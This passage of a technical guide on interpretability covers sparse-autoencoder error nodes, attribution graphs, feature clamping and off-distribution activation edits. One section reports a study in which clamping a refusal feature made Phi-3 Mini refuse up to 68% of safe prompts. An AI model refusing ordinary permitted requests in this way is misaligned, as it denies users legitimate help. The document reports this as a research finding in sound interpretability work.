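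Ge and colleagues instead removed all SAE errors from their graphs at the start, because nobody can interpret them. Every remaining path then begins at a node that could be labeled. But the graph also omits anything the model computes with the errors, and readers cannot tell from it how much is missing. Keeping error nodes seems better, provided the researcher also reports the scores without them.

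### Replacement models and attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output as a sparse sum of features. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The error is the true MLP output minus the predicted one.

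Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound across the replacement model's layers, as they do when SAE reconstructions replace activations at several layers.

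Matching the original model on half the prompts is not enough to explain one particular answer. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that adds the missing error back as a constant at every layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and the normalization scaling factors at their original values. The local model reproduces the original output exactly, but only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

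In the attribution graph of this local model, the nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens, and each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. This is the frozen convention, so in the two-layer example the graph would give A an effect of −4 and would not trace the other −2 back to A. In the graphs of Marks and colleagues, errors have incoming edges, and a path can run from a feature through an error to the output.

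### How much influence comes from error nodes

To measure the influence of error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Absolute values are needed because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Ge and colleagues found a feature for text inside square brackets that, on one token, received 314% of its activation from an opening-bracket feature. Negative contributions from other features, including one for closing brackets, offset the excess. The drawback of absolute values is that two error nodes contributing +5 and −5 count as 10 units of influence, although their net effect is zero.

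Two scores summarize the graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. If 90% of every node's input comes from features or tokens, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score over paths of five steps is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

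On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built with separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, has scores of 0.78 and 0.37. So 39% of the influence starts at error nodes in the cross-layer graph and 63% in the per-layer graph, even though the two graphs are almost equally complete.

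Most of the gap probably comes from differences in path length. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer graph and 3.7 for the per-layer one. As a rough check, $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the measured scores. Cross-layer features shorten paths by merging a chain of similar features in successive layers into one. However, if the original model computes the result in several steps, the shorter path misdescribes that computation but still raises the replacement score.

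Later work reports somewhat higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ from those in the earlier work, so the higher scores don't show that the method has improved. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, its cross-layer design scores 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than the per-layer equivalent, a much smaller gap than in the telephone example.

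A graph with a high replacement score can also be hard to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of the model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. This graph has no errors because it replaces nothing, but many of its nodes are polysemantic.

Ameisen and colleagues prune the least influential nodes and count them as errors, so the graphs that people read score lower than the full ones. For one prompt about completing an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

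Neither score accounts for how attention patterns form, because the graph takes them as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, so a researcher could find few error nodes and still miss the mechanism.

### Checking a graph in the original model

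The local model matches the original's output by construction, but it might respond differently to an edit. Ameisen and colleagues therefore edit features in the original model and compare the results with the graph.

A cross-layer feature is harder to edit because it writes to several layers. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and that in the original model the contribution at layer 2 causes the one at layer 3. If the researcher adds 1 unit at layer 2, layer 3 will produce its unit as a result. Adding another unit at layer 3 gives 2 units there, which counts the feature twice.

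Constrained patching avoids this:

1. Choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5.
2. From the unedited run, compute what each MLP output in the range would be if only the chosen feature's contribution changed.
3. Run the model with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values.
4. Let the original MLPs after layer 5 run normally, and measure the later features and the output.

Within the range, the errors keep their original values and the edit has no indirect effects. After the range, the real MLPs respond to the edit, including through any computation that the graph represented only as error nodes. The attention patterns stay fixed throughout, so the test can't detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

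An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range after each change. This captures the knock-on effects, but repeated encoding and decoding adds errors. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking a graph because the edit is less precise.

Some of the agreement in these tests follows from how the edge weights are calculated. With attention fixed, the direct effect of feature A on feature B is the same linear calculation that gave the edge its weight, so editing A will almost certainly change B as predicted. If the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, the informative results are the changes in C and in the word's probability.

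The results are encouraging over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, and the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. They also applied the same perturbations to the local and original models. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but were, if anything, slightly worse on this test.

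"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" usually edits groups of related features in its case studies, tries several layer ranges, and uses the one with the largest effect. This makes a positive result easier to get, but a striking or very specific result is still hard to explain away. For example, on the prompt "36+59=", reversing the sign of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for a number ending in 6 made the model confidently answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct, and the last digit changed to that of 9 + 9. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning (6 + 6) would give 92.

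### What a large error share allows a researcher to claim

The arithmetic result supports the claim that a path through features for the last digit matters to the answer. That claim can hold even if the graph is incomplete, because the edit took place in the original model with the errors present. The result doesn't show that the graph contains everything the model uses to add. For most circuits with a large error share, a researcher can likewise establish that some named paths matter but not that there are no others.

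A circuit can be useful even when its error nodes are unexplained. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the answer perfectly. They examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% would be chance. The remaining 4 points above chance may come from the error nodes or from features they kept.

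People disagree about how much the error nodes matter when the aim is explanation. Defenders of these methods argue that researchers measure and report the errors, and test their claims by intervening in the real model. Marks and colleagues describe error nodes as a principled way to separate what SAEs have captured from what they have not, and observed that the errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better. Ameisen and colleagues found mechanisms that intervention experiments supported despite the errors, and they call their circuits partial descriptions.

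The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* objects that attribution graphs look like full explanations even though error nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the influence, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts. It argues that these unexplained nodes undermine the purpose of searching for interpretable circuits. Ameisen and colleagues report such a case. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, which it refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the input to the refusal features.

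The objection seems right about explanation, and a moderate error share doesn't fully answer it, because describing the error's effect as a share treats the parts as adding up. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, one carried by a feature and the other by the error, and both are 4. Setting either to 0 reduces the output from 4 to 0, so each is responsible for all of it. The results of Marks and colleagues look more like this than like a sum, since ablating a few features destroyed the behaviour, and removing the residual-stream errors largely destroyed it too.

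A researcher can test whether the mechanism under study runs through the errors by measuring the indirect effect of each error node, which is the change in output when that error alone is replaced with its value from a contrasting prompt. If giving "The teacher" the errors from "The teachers" shifts the model's prediction towards "are", the errors carry information about grammatical number, and a circuit of named features omits part of the mechanism. If the output hardly changes, the errors probably don't carry the difference between the two prompts. They may still carry information the model uses on both prompts, such as whatever makes it expect a verb, and swapping the errors would not reveal it.

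## Choosing the clamp value and the token positions

Clamping a feature to $c$ while keeping the reconstruction error adds $(c - z_i)\,d_i$ to the activation. Besides the feature and layer, the researcher has to choose the value $c$ and the tokens on which to apply it, and different choices test different claims. For example, setting a feature to zero can have no effect while setting it to ten times its maximum has a dramatic one, and these results don't conflict.

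### What each value tests

Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are", and the dictionary has a feature for plural subjects. The feature's highest observed strength is 8. Half of the test prompts have a plural subject, and the feature's strength on the subject token is 6 in those prompts and 0 in the rest. The table shows how much each clamp value changes the feature's strength on that token.

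| Value of $c$ | Change, plural subject | Change, singular subject | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | 0 | Does the output depend on the feature being active? |
| Average over the task (3) | −3 | +3 | Does the output depend on how the feature varies within the task? |
| Value from the opposite prompt | −6 | +6 | Does the feature carry the difference between these two prompts? |
| Negative (−6) | −12 | −6 | How does the model respond to the reverse of the direction? |
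| Ten times the maximum (80) | +74 | +80 | What can the direction make the model do? |

Clamping a feature to zero is the most literal way to remove it, but this also removes the activation that all the prompts share. Mean ablation, which Marks and colleagues used for their agreement circuits, keeps that shared activation. The mean is therefore more useful for studying what determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are", while zero is better for testing whether the model relies on the feature at all.

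Clamping to the average, which is 3 in the example, gives the plural feature a strength it never has on these prompts. The average also depends heavily on the dataset. A feature that is active on 0.1% of general text, with strength 6 when active, has an average of 0.006 on that text, which is practically zero. "Mean ablation" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher names the text and says whether the average is computed separately for each token position.

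A clamp value taken from another prompt is at least one that the feature takes in a similar context. The two prompts need matching token positions, as with "The teacher" and "The teachers". The swap is worth running in both directions. Setting the feature to 0 in the plural prompt tests whether the model needs it to answer "are". Setting it to 6 in the singular prompt tests whether the feature is enough to change the answer while everything else stays singular.

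Clamping a feature to a negative value does more than remove it. Setting it to zero already removes its contribution, so any further change comes from subtracting the feature's direction, which the feature itself never does. This can produce striking behaviour, as with the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The one exception is when shrinkage makes the encoder's estimate of the feature's strength too low. If the estimate is 1 unit too low, setting $c = -1$ on the tokens where the feature is active removes the part that zeroing leaves behind.

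### Zeroing and amplifying act on different tokens

Zeroing a feature changes only the tokens on which it is active. If the feature is inactive throughout the test prompts, zeroing it has no effect, even if the model uses it on other prompts. Researchers should check that $z_i$ is above zero somewhere in each prompt before they interpret a null result.

If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, clamping it to a high value at every token means that 99.9% of the edits are on tokens where it was inactive. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for functions that add numbers and clamped it on code that contained no addition. The model then behaved as if it had been asked to add. This supports the feature's label, but testing whether the model relies on the feature for ordinary addition code would require removing it there.

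Multiplying a feature's observed strength by a factor, as Gu and colleagues do with image patches, amplifies the feature without activating it anywhere new. Doubling turns 6 into 12 and leaves 0 at 0. Multiplying is a better match for zeroing than a fixed clamp is, because multiplying and zeroing both change only the tokens where the feature is already active. However, multiplying can't show what happens when the feature appears in a new context.

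### How large the step is

Templeton and colleagues measured clamp values in multiples of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10. They clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10, while clamping a transit infrastructure feature to 5 made the model mention a bridge. Values as extreme as ±100 typically produced nonsense.

A multiple of the maximum doesn't show how large the edit is compared with the rest of the activation. Suppose activations at the chosen layer have a typical length (norm) of 40, the feature's maximum is 8, and its decoder direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the activation. Clamping it to ten times its maximum adds a vector of length 80, and the new norm is

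$$\sqrt{40^2 + 80^2} \approx 89.4$$

Later attention and MLP blocks normalize their input by rescaling it to a standard length. Everything that was in the activation before the edit therefore reaches them at $40/89.4$, or about 45%, of its former size.

| Clamp value, as a multiple of the maximum | Length of the added vector | New norm | Share left for the original content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40.8 | 98% |
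| 2.5 | 20 | 44.7 | 89% |
| 5 | 40 | 56.6 | 71% |
| 10 | 80 | 89.4 | 45% |
| 100 | 800 | 801 | 5% |

In this example, a step of half the norm is only 2.5 times the maximum, and it leaves the other content almost intact. At ten times the maximum, every other feature loses more than half of its relative strength. This loss could change the output even if the later layers don't use the direction itself. At 100 times the maximum, the later layers receive almost no information about the text, so incoherent output is unsurprising.

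An attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration in an open model reached its limit much earlier. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a layer 15 Eiffel Tower feature with a highest observed strength of 4.77. The workable strength depended on the prompt. With 8 units of the direction added, the model answered "Who are you?" as though it were a large metal structure, and with 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 units and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

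In a sweep over 50 prompts, the best strength was about half the typical activation norm, or twice the feature's maximum. The score combined mentioning the tower, following the instruction and writing fluently, and only a narrow range of strengths scored well. At the same ratio, ten times the maximum would be two and a half times the norm. It isn't clear why ten times the maximum worked in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Sonnet is a larger model, but the Golden Gate feature's maximum may also have been smaller relative to the activation norm.

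Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed such high values because a clamp leaves related features unchanged. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, steering two and then eight features at once, in several layers, brought only marginal gains. This is weak evidence against the explanation, which concerns the different concepts that normally accompany the clamped one. The experimenters had kept only features specifically about the Eiffel Tower and discarded those about Paris or towers in general.

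### Comparing strengths between models and features

Raw clamp values mean little outside one combination of model, layer and SAE. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average norms of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, at the layers they steered. Adding 100 units would be a 6% nudge in the Qwen model and almost three times the norm in the Llama model. Differences in how SAEs normalize their inputs add to the problem, as Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, points out when comparing results for Llama and Gemma. A more portable figure is the length of the step divided by the norm of the activation:

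$$r = \frac{|c - z_i|\,\lVert d_i \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Even within one model, $r$ varies between tokens. In the Qwen model, the average norm was 1,577 over prompt tokens and about 840 over generated ones. Adding 1,000 units therefore gives an $r$ of 0.63 on an average prompt token and 1.19 on an average generated one. The massive activation on the first token can also inflate the average norm, so the median over the other tokens is safer.

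The strength needed also differs between features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict it from the decoder alone, using how many other decoder directions lie near the feature's own and how similar the nearest ones are. The rank correlation between these measures and the strength needed for a fixed effect was at most about 0.55 in absolute value, and 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The measures could help someone decide which features to try first, but even the higher correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. In deep layers, the strength needed exceeded the largest values Khan and colleagues tried.

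Steering more strongly doesn't always strengthen the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose strongest examples contain disclaimers about being an AI. On questions about the model's identity, the unsteered model gave a disclaimer 87.5% of the time. When they added 1,000 units of the feature's direction, it never gave one. At 500 units, it answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A researcher who tried only one high value would conclude that the feature suppresses disclaimers, contrary to its label.

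Their other examples show why it is necessary to read the outputs. One feature's effect changed steadily with strength. Another's seemed to rise and fall like the disclaimer feature's, but the text had broken down at high strengths. Unlike a single clamp value, a sweep over strengths with sample outputs at each one can distinguish these cases.

### Clamping compared with adding

*Qwen-Scope* describes steering by adding a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction. On tokens where the feature is inactive, this is equivalent to clamping. Amplification mostly acts on such tokens, so the choice between the two methods might matter little.

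The difference between clamping a feature and adding a fixed amount to it can matter more as the model generates text. Once the model has begun to write about the Eiffel Tower, the feature may become active without intervention, and a fixed addition then pushes it higher than a clamp would. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping made the model refer to the tower more often without making its writing less fluent.

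Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found the opposite in Google's Gemma models, where adding worked better. AxBench is a benchmark for steering methods. It covers 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

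$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Steering with SAE features scored about 0.2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9.

The Eiffel Tower experiment used the same kind of score. Before the switch to clamping, its average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages is 1.0, but the average score per answer was only 0.44. Many answers must have received a low rating on at least one of the three, so even the best single strength suited only some of the prompts.

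The two findings about clamping come from different models, SAEs and concepts. AxBench covers hundreds of concepts and the other experiment covers one, so AxBench is better evidence about a typical feature. The gain from clamping is hard to explain by stronger steering, because the encoder never outputs a negative number, so clamping a feature to 9 raises it by at most 9. The experimenters suggest that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the concept, but they did not test this.

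In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They clamped features in Gemma-2-9B and kept the reconstruction error. For each feature, they tried 20 strengths from 100 to 575, using cross-validation to choose the strength on some instructions and score it on others. They say AxBench used one strength for all features. They also labeled features in a new way, by matching each feature's activity to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several subjects, the scores were about level with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than full fine-tuning, though prompting still did better.

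Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the labels and the selection of features, so this doesn't settle the dispute in favour of clamping. When they tested 100 random features with their published labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing features whose effects match their labels.

### Which tokens to edit

Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature at every token position. When the clamp value is zero, the choice of positions matters only if it excludes some tokens where the feature is active.

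Editing only the last token, where the model predicts the next word, tests a narrower claim. For example, in the prompt "The teachers near the school", a plural feature may be active on "teachers". In an early layer, the information about grammatical number is still on that token, so zeroing the feature at the last token does nothing. Once attention has copied the information to the last token in a later layer, zeroing the feature at "teachers" no longer affects the prediction. A null result at one position in one layer is therefore weak evidence, and it helps to repeat the test at other positions and layers.

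When amplifying a feature, the effective strength depends on how many tokens are edited. If an attention head attends equally to 100 tokens, its average contains the full added vector when the same vector is added to all of them, but only a hundredth of it when one token is edited. A clamp value that works when applied at every position may seem ineffective at a single one, so comparisons of strengths should use the same positions.

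In vision models, the same choice applies to regions of the image. Gu and colleagues edit only the patches where the feature is strongest, to avoid changing unrelated parts of the image.

The first token needs separate treatment. In many models it is a special marker, and because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the marker's activation is the same for every prompt. A feature active on it therefore can't explain why two prompts get different answers. The first token also often has massive activations, and a change of ordinary size is negligible beside them. An SAE trained without these activations may assign the feature a spurious value there, in which case zeroing the feature disturbs the activation without removing anything from it.

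Leaving the first token unedited avoids this and barely weakens a test of prompt-specific behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen included the first token and got good steering results, so including it isn't always harmful. For a reliance test, the simplest check is to run the edit with and without the first token. If the result changes, the effect depends partly on a position that contains no information about the prompt.

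When the model writes more than one token, the experimenter must also choose which tokens to edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add their vector to the prompt, including the formatting tokens of the chat template, and to each generated token, which is sensible for steering. But after the first changed word, the edited and unedited runs are continuing different texts, so later differences may come from the words already written. Running both versions on the same fixed text and comparing their predictions token by token makes a cleaner reliance test.

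### Harm to general ability

A clamp can produce the intended behaviour and still damage much of the model's other behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a feature to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They found the feature among those active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They made the edit at layer 6, kept the reconstruction error, and compared the edited model with the original, so any damage came from the clamp itself.

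They chose clamp values of 10 and 12 because the model's answers mostly began to change at values above 10. The table gives refusal rates on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, and accuracy on the standard benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
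|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by about 5 percentage points, but lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. At a clamp of 12, the model had lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

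O'Brien and colleagues found no benchmark question that the steered model refused, so refusals don't explain these losses. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C much more often than the others. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy also lowered benchmark scores, sometimes by more than clamping the refusal feature did, so the damage isn't specific to the refusal feature. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80%, but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%.

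O'Brien and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. A large step may reduce the relative strength of everything else in the activation, as in the norm example, or the later layers may respond badly to an activation they never normally receive, which requires a separate check. Whatever the cause, a large effect on the target behaviour is weak evidence about one feature if the same clamp also lowers mathematics scores by 12 points. Anyone amplifying a feature should run an unrelated benchmark at the same strength and positions.

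Simple checks on the text can miss this kind of harm. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common detectors for repeated loops and abnormal lengths flagged no failures at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Phi-3 Mini's output also remained broadly coherent while its benchmark scores fell.

For practical use, O'Brien and colleagues suggest clamping the refusal feature only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as potentially unsafe, so that ordinary questions go to the unedited model. Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering scores but still call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed systems.

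## Checking whether the edited activation is off-distribution

Even when the researcher keeps the reconstruction error, the edited vector can be off-distribution. It may then activate parts of the later layers that are normally inactive. If those parts change the output, the researcher learns little about how the model ordinarily works.

### Why edits tend to leave the natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) calls an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations the model naturally produces for the kind of input the researcher wants to imitate.

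A geometric argument by Grant and colleagues suggests that divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and lies outside the disc. They prove that the only convex shapes that contain every such combination of their points are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

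Clamping a feature to its value from another prompt combines that value with the current prompt's values for the other features. The edited activation is sure to stay on-distribution only if every value of the clamped feature can occur with every combination of values of the others. The Golden Gate Bridge feature doesn't meet this condition, because the features for bridges and landmarks are usually active when it is.

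Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models for three interventions: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping a learned subspace between inputs. They used earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that points in one cloud must move to match another. In all three cases, edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The SAE test used 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no feature edited, so it measures the effect of dropping the reconstruction error. It did not include a clamp that preserves the error.

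### Harmless divergence and hidden pathways

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't change the result of later computation. If a layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a vector with $Wv = 0$, then $W(x + v) = Wx$. Grant and colleagues extend this to any function $\psi$, such as all the remaining layers together, by defining the behavioural null space as the set of vectors $v$ for which $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ at every $x$ in a chosen set. This condition is hard to meet in the residual stream because every later layer reads from the same running total.

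An unusual combination can also be harmless when the model uses only part of the information. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, which is 0.2 on short texts and 0.9 on long ones. Setting the coordinate to 0.2 on a long text creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

Divergence is pernicious when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural activations in that context but affects the output after the edit. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

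$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network answers "class A" if the score $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| Activation | Input | Hidden units | Score |
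|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, as the researcher hoped. But the edited B1 gets its whole score from $u_3$, which is zero on every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the output would think the result confirmed a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

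The extra activity in $u_3$ can also cause errors in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add another layer with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. With natural activations, the network outputs C only when the signal is above 1.25. With the edited B1, $u_3$ also contributes to class C, so a signal above 0.75 is enough. The edit therefore appears to work at a signal of 0.5, but at 1 the network wrongly outputs C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context, so they recommend reporting the divergence and trying the edit in varied contexts.

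These hand-built networks show that hidden pathways are possible, but not how often clamping a feature activates one in a trained language model.

### Training edits to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues' remedy is for distributed alignment search, a method that learns new coordinates for the activation so that one group of them carries a chosen variable. The researcher copies this group from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as expected. For each edited activation $x'$, Grant and colleagues average natural activations that have the variable values the edit should produce. They call this average $m$ a counterfactual latent vector, and add a term to the training loss that rewards being close to it:

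$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x' - m \rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(x', m)$$

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without making the edits less accurate. Grant and colleagues also trained with this term alone on synthetic data with ten classes, applying it only to the coordinates that carried the variables. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary training. The edits also transferred better to classes not seen in training. Across 30 training runs, the divergence measured during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

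This loss can't improve an ordinary feature clamp, because the decoder direction is already fixed, leaving nothing to train. A researcher can still use the target $m$, for example by averaging activations from natural prompts that have the wanted feature value and similar content, then measuring how far the clamped activation is from that average. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

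### Activation plateaus

A small edit may have little effect even if it takes the activation off-distribution. Heimersheim and Mendel found that later layers change little when a real GPT-2 activation is moved a small distance, but change abruptly beyond some point. They found these regions of little change, called activation plateaus, around real activations but not around random points with the same mean and covariance. This suggests that the model corrects small amounts of noise in activations like those it normally produces.

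Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues used this behaviour to test whether a vector built from SAE features resembles a real activation (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024). They took 1,000 prompts of ten tokens and moved the layer 1 activation at the last token towards a target, in 100 steps of 0.5 units. Activations there typically have a length of about 56. At each step they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved, and recorded the step at which this distance rose fastest.

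They built the synthetic targets by replacing the starting activation's features with others of the same strengths. One version replaced each feature with one that is active about equally often. A more structured version matched how often the strongest feature is active and the cosine similarity between it and every other feature. The last column of the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions (0 means they are identical).

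| Target | Average step of fastest change | Gap from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Synthetic, structured | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, matched by frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

Much of the structured vectors' apparent advantage as imitations seems to come from their being closer to the starting activation than the frequency-matched vectors were. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured each step as a percentage of the way to the target, the gap was 0.22 for the structured vectors, 0.27 for the frequency-matched ones and 0.19 for features chosen at random.

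Another problem with comparing targets this way is that each step subtracts part of the original activation, as in the control that Lee and Heimersheim replaced. They think this subtraction probably explains why GPT-2 had seemed more sensitive to real directions than to random ones.

In a second experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues tested for plateaus directly. They started from each kind of vector, moved towards a random point, and counted the steps until the final layer's activation had moved by 20 units. Real activations had the most pronounced plateaus and frequency-matched vectors the least. The structured vectors had plateaus about as weak as those of random points. Plain SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so losing the reconstruction error is not the main reason the synthetic vectors lacked them. Their combinations of features must differ from natural ones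 in some way that affects how the model processes them.

The model may therefore be less tolerant of noise than normal when valid features are combined in an unusual way. Clamping one feature is probably a much milder change, since the synthetic vectors replaced every active feature, typically about 21. The experiment also covers only one early layer of a small model.

### When features cancel

Perfect reconstruction gives no protection against divergence. Delisle and Tan give an example in which the activation is $a v$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $a$ is positive. Let $u$ be a unit vector perpendicular to $v$, and suppose the SAE has two features at angles $+\theta$ and $-\theta$ to $v$:

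$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Giving each a strength of $a/(2\cos\theta)$ reconstructs the activation exactly, because their sideways parts cancel:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a v$$

The error is zero, so it makes no difference whether the researcher keeps it. Zeroing $d_+$ leaves

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\, d_- = \frac{a}{2}\, v - \frac{a}{2}\tan\theta\; u$$

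Half of the original content remains, along with a sideways component that the original activation didn't have.

| Angle $\theta$ | Strength of each feature | Left along $v$ | Sideways component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50a | 0.50a | 0 |
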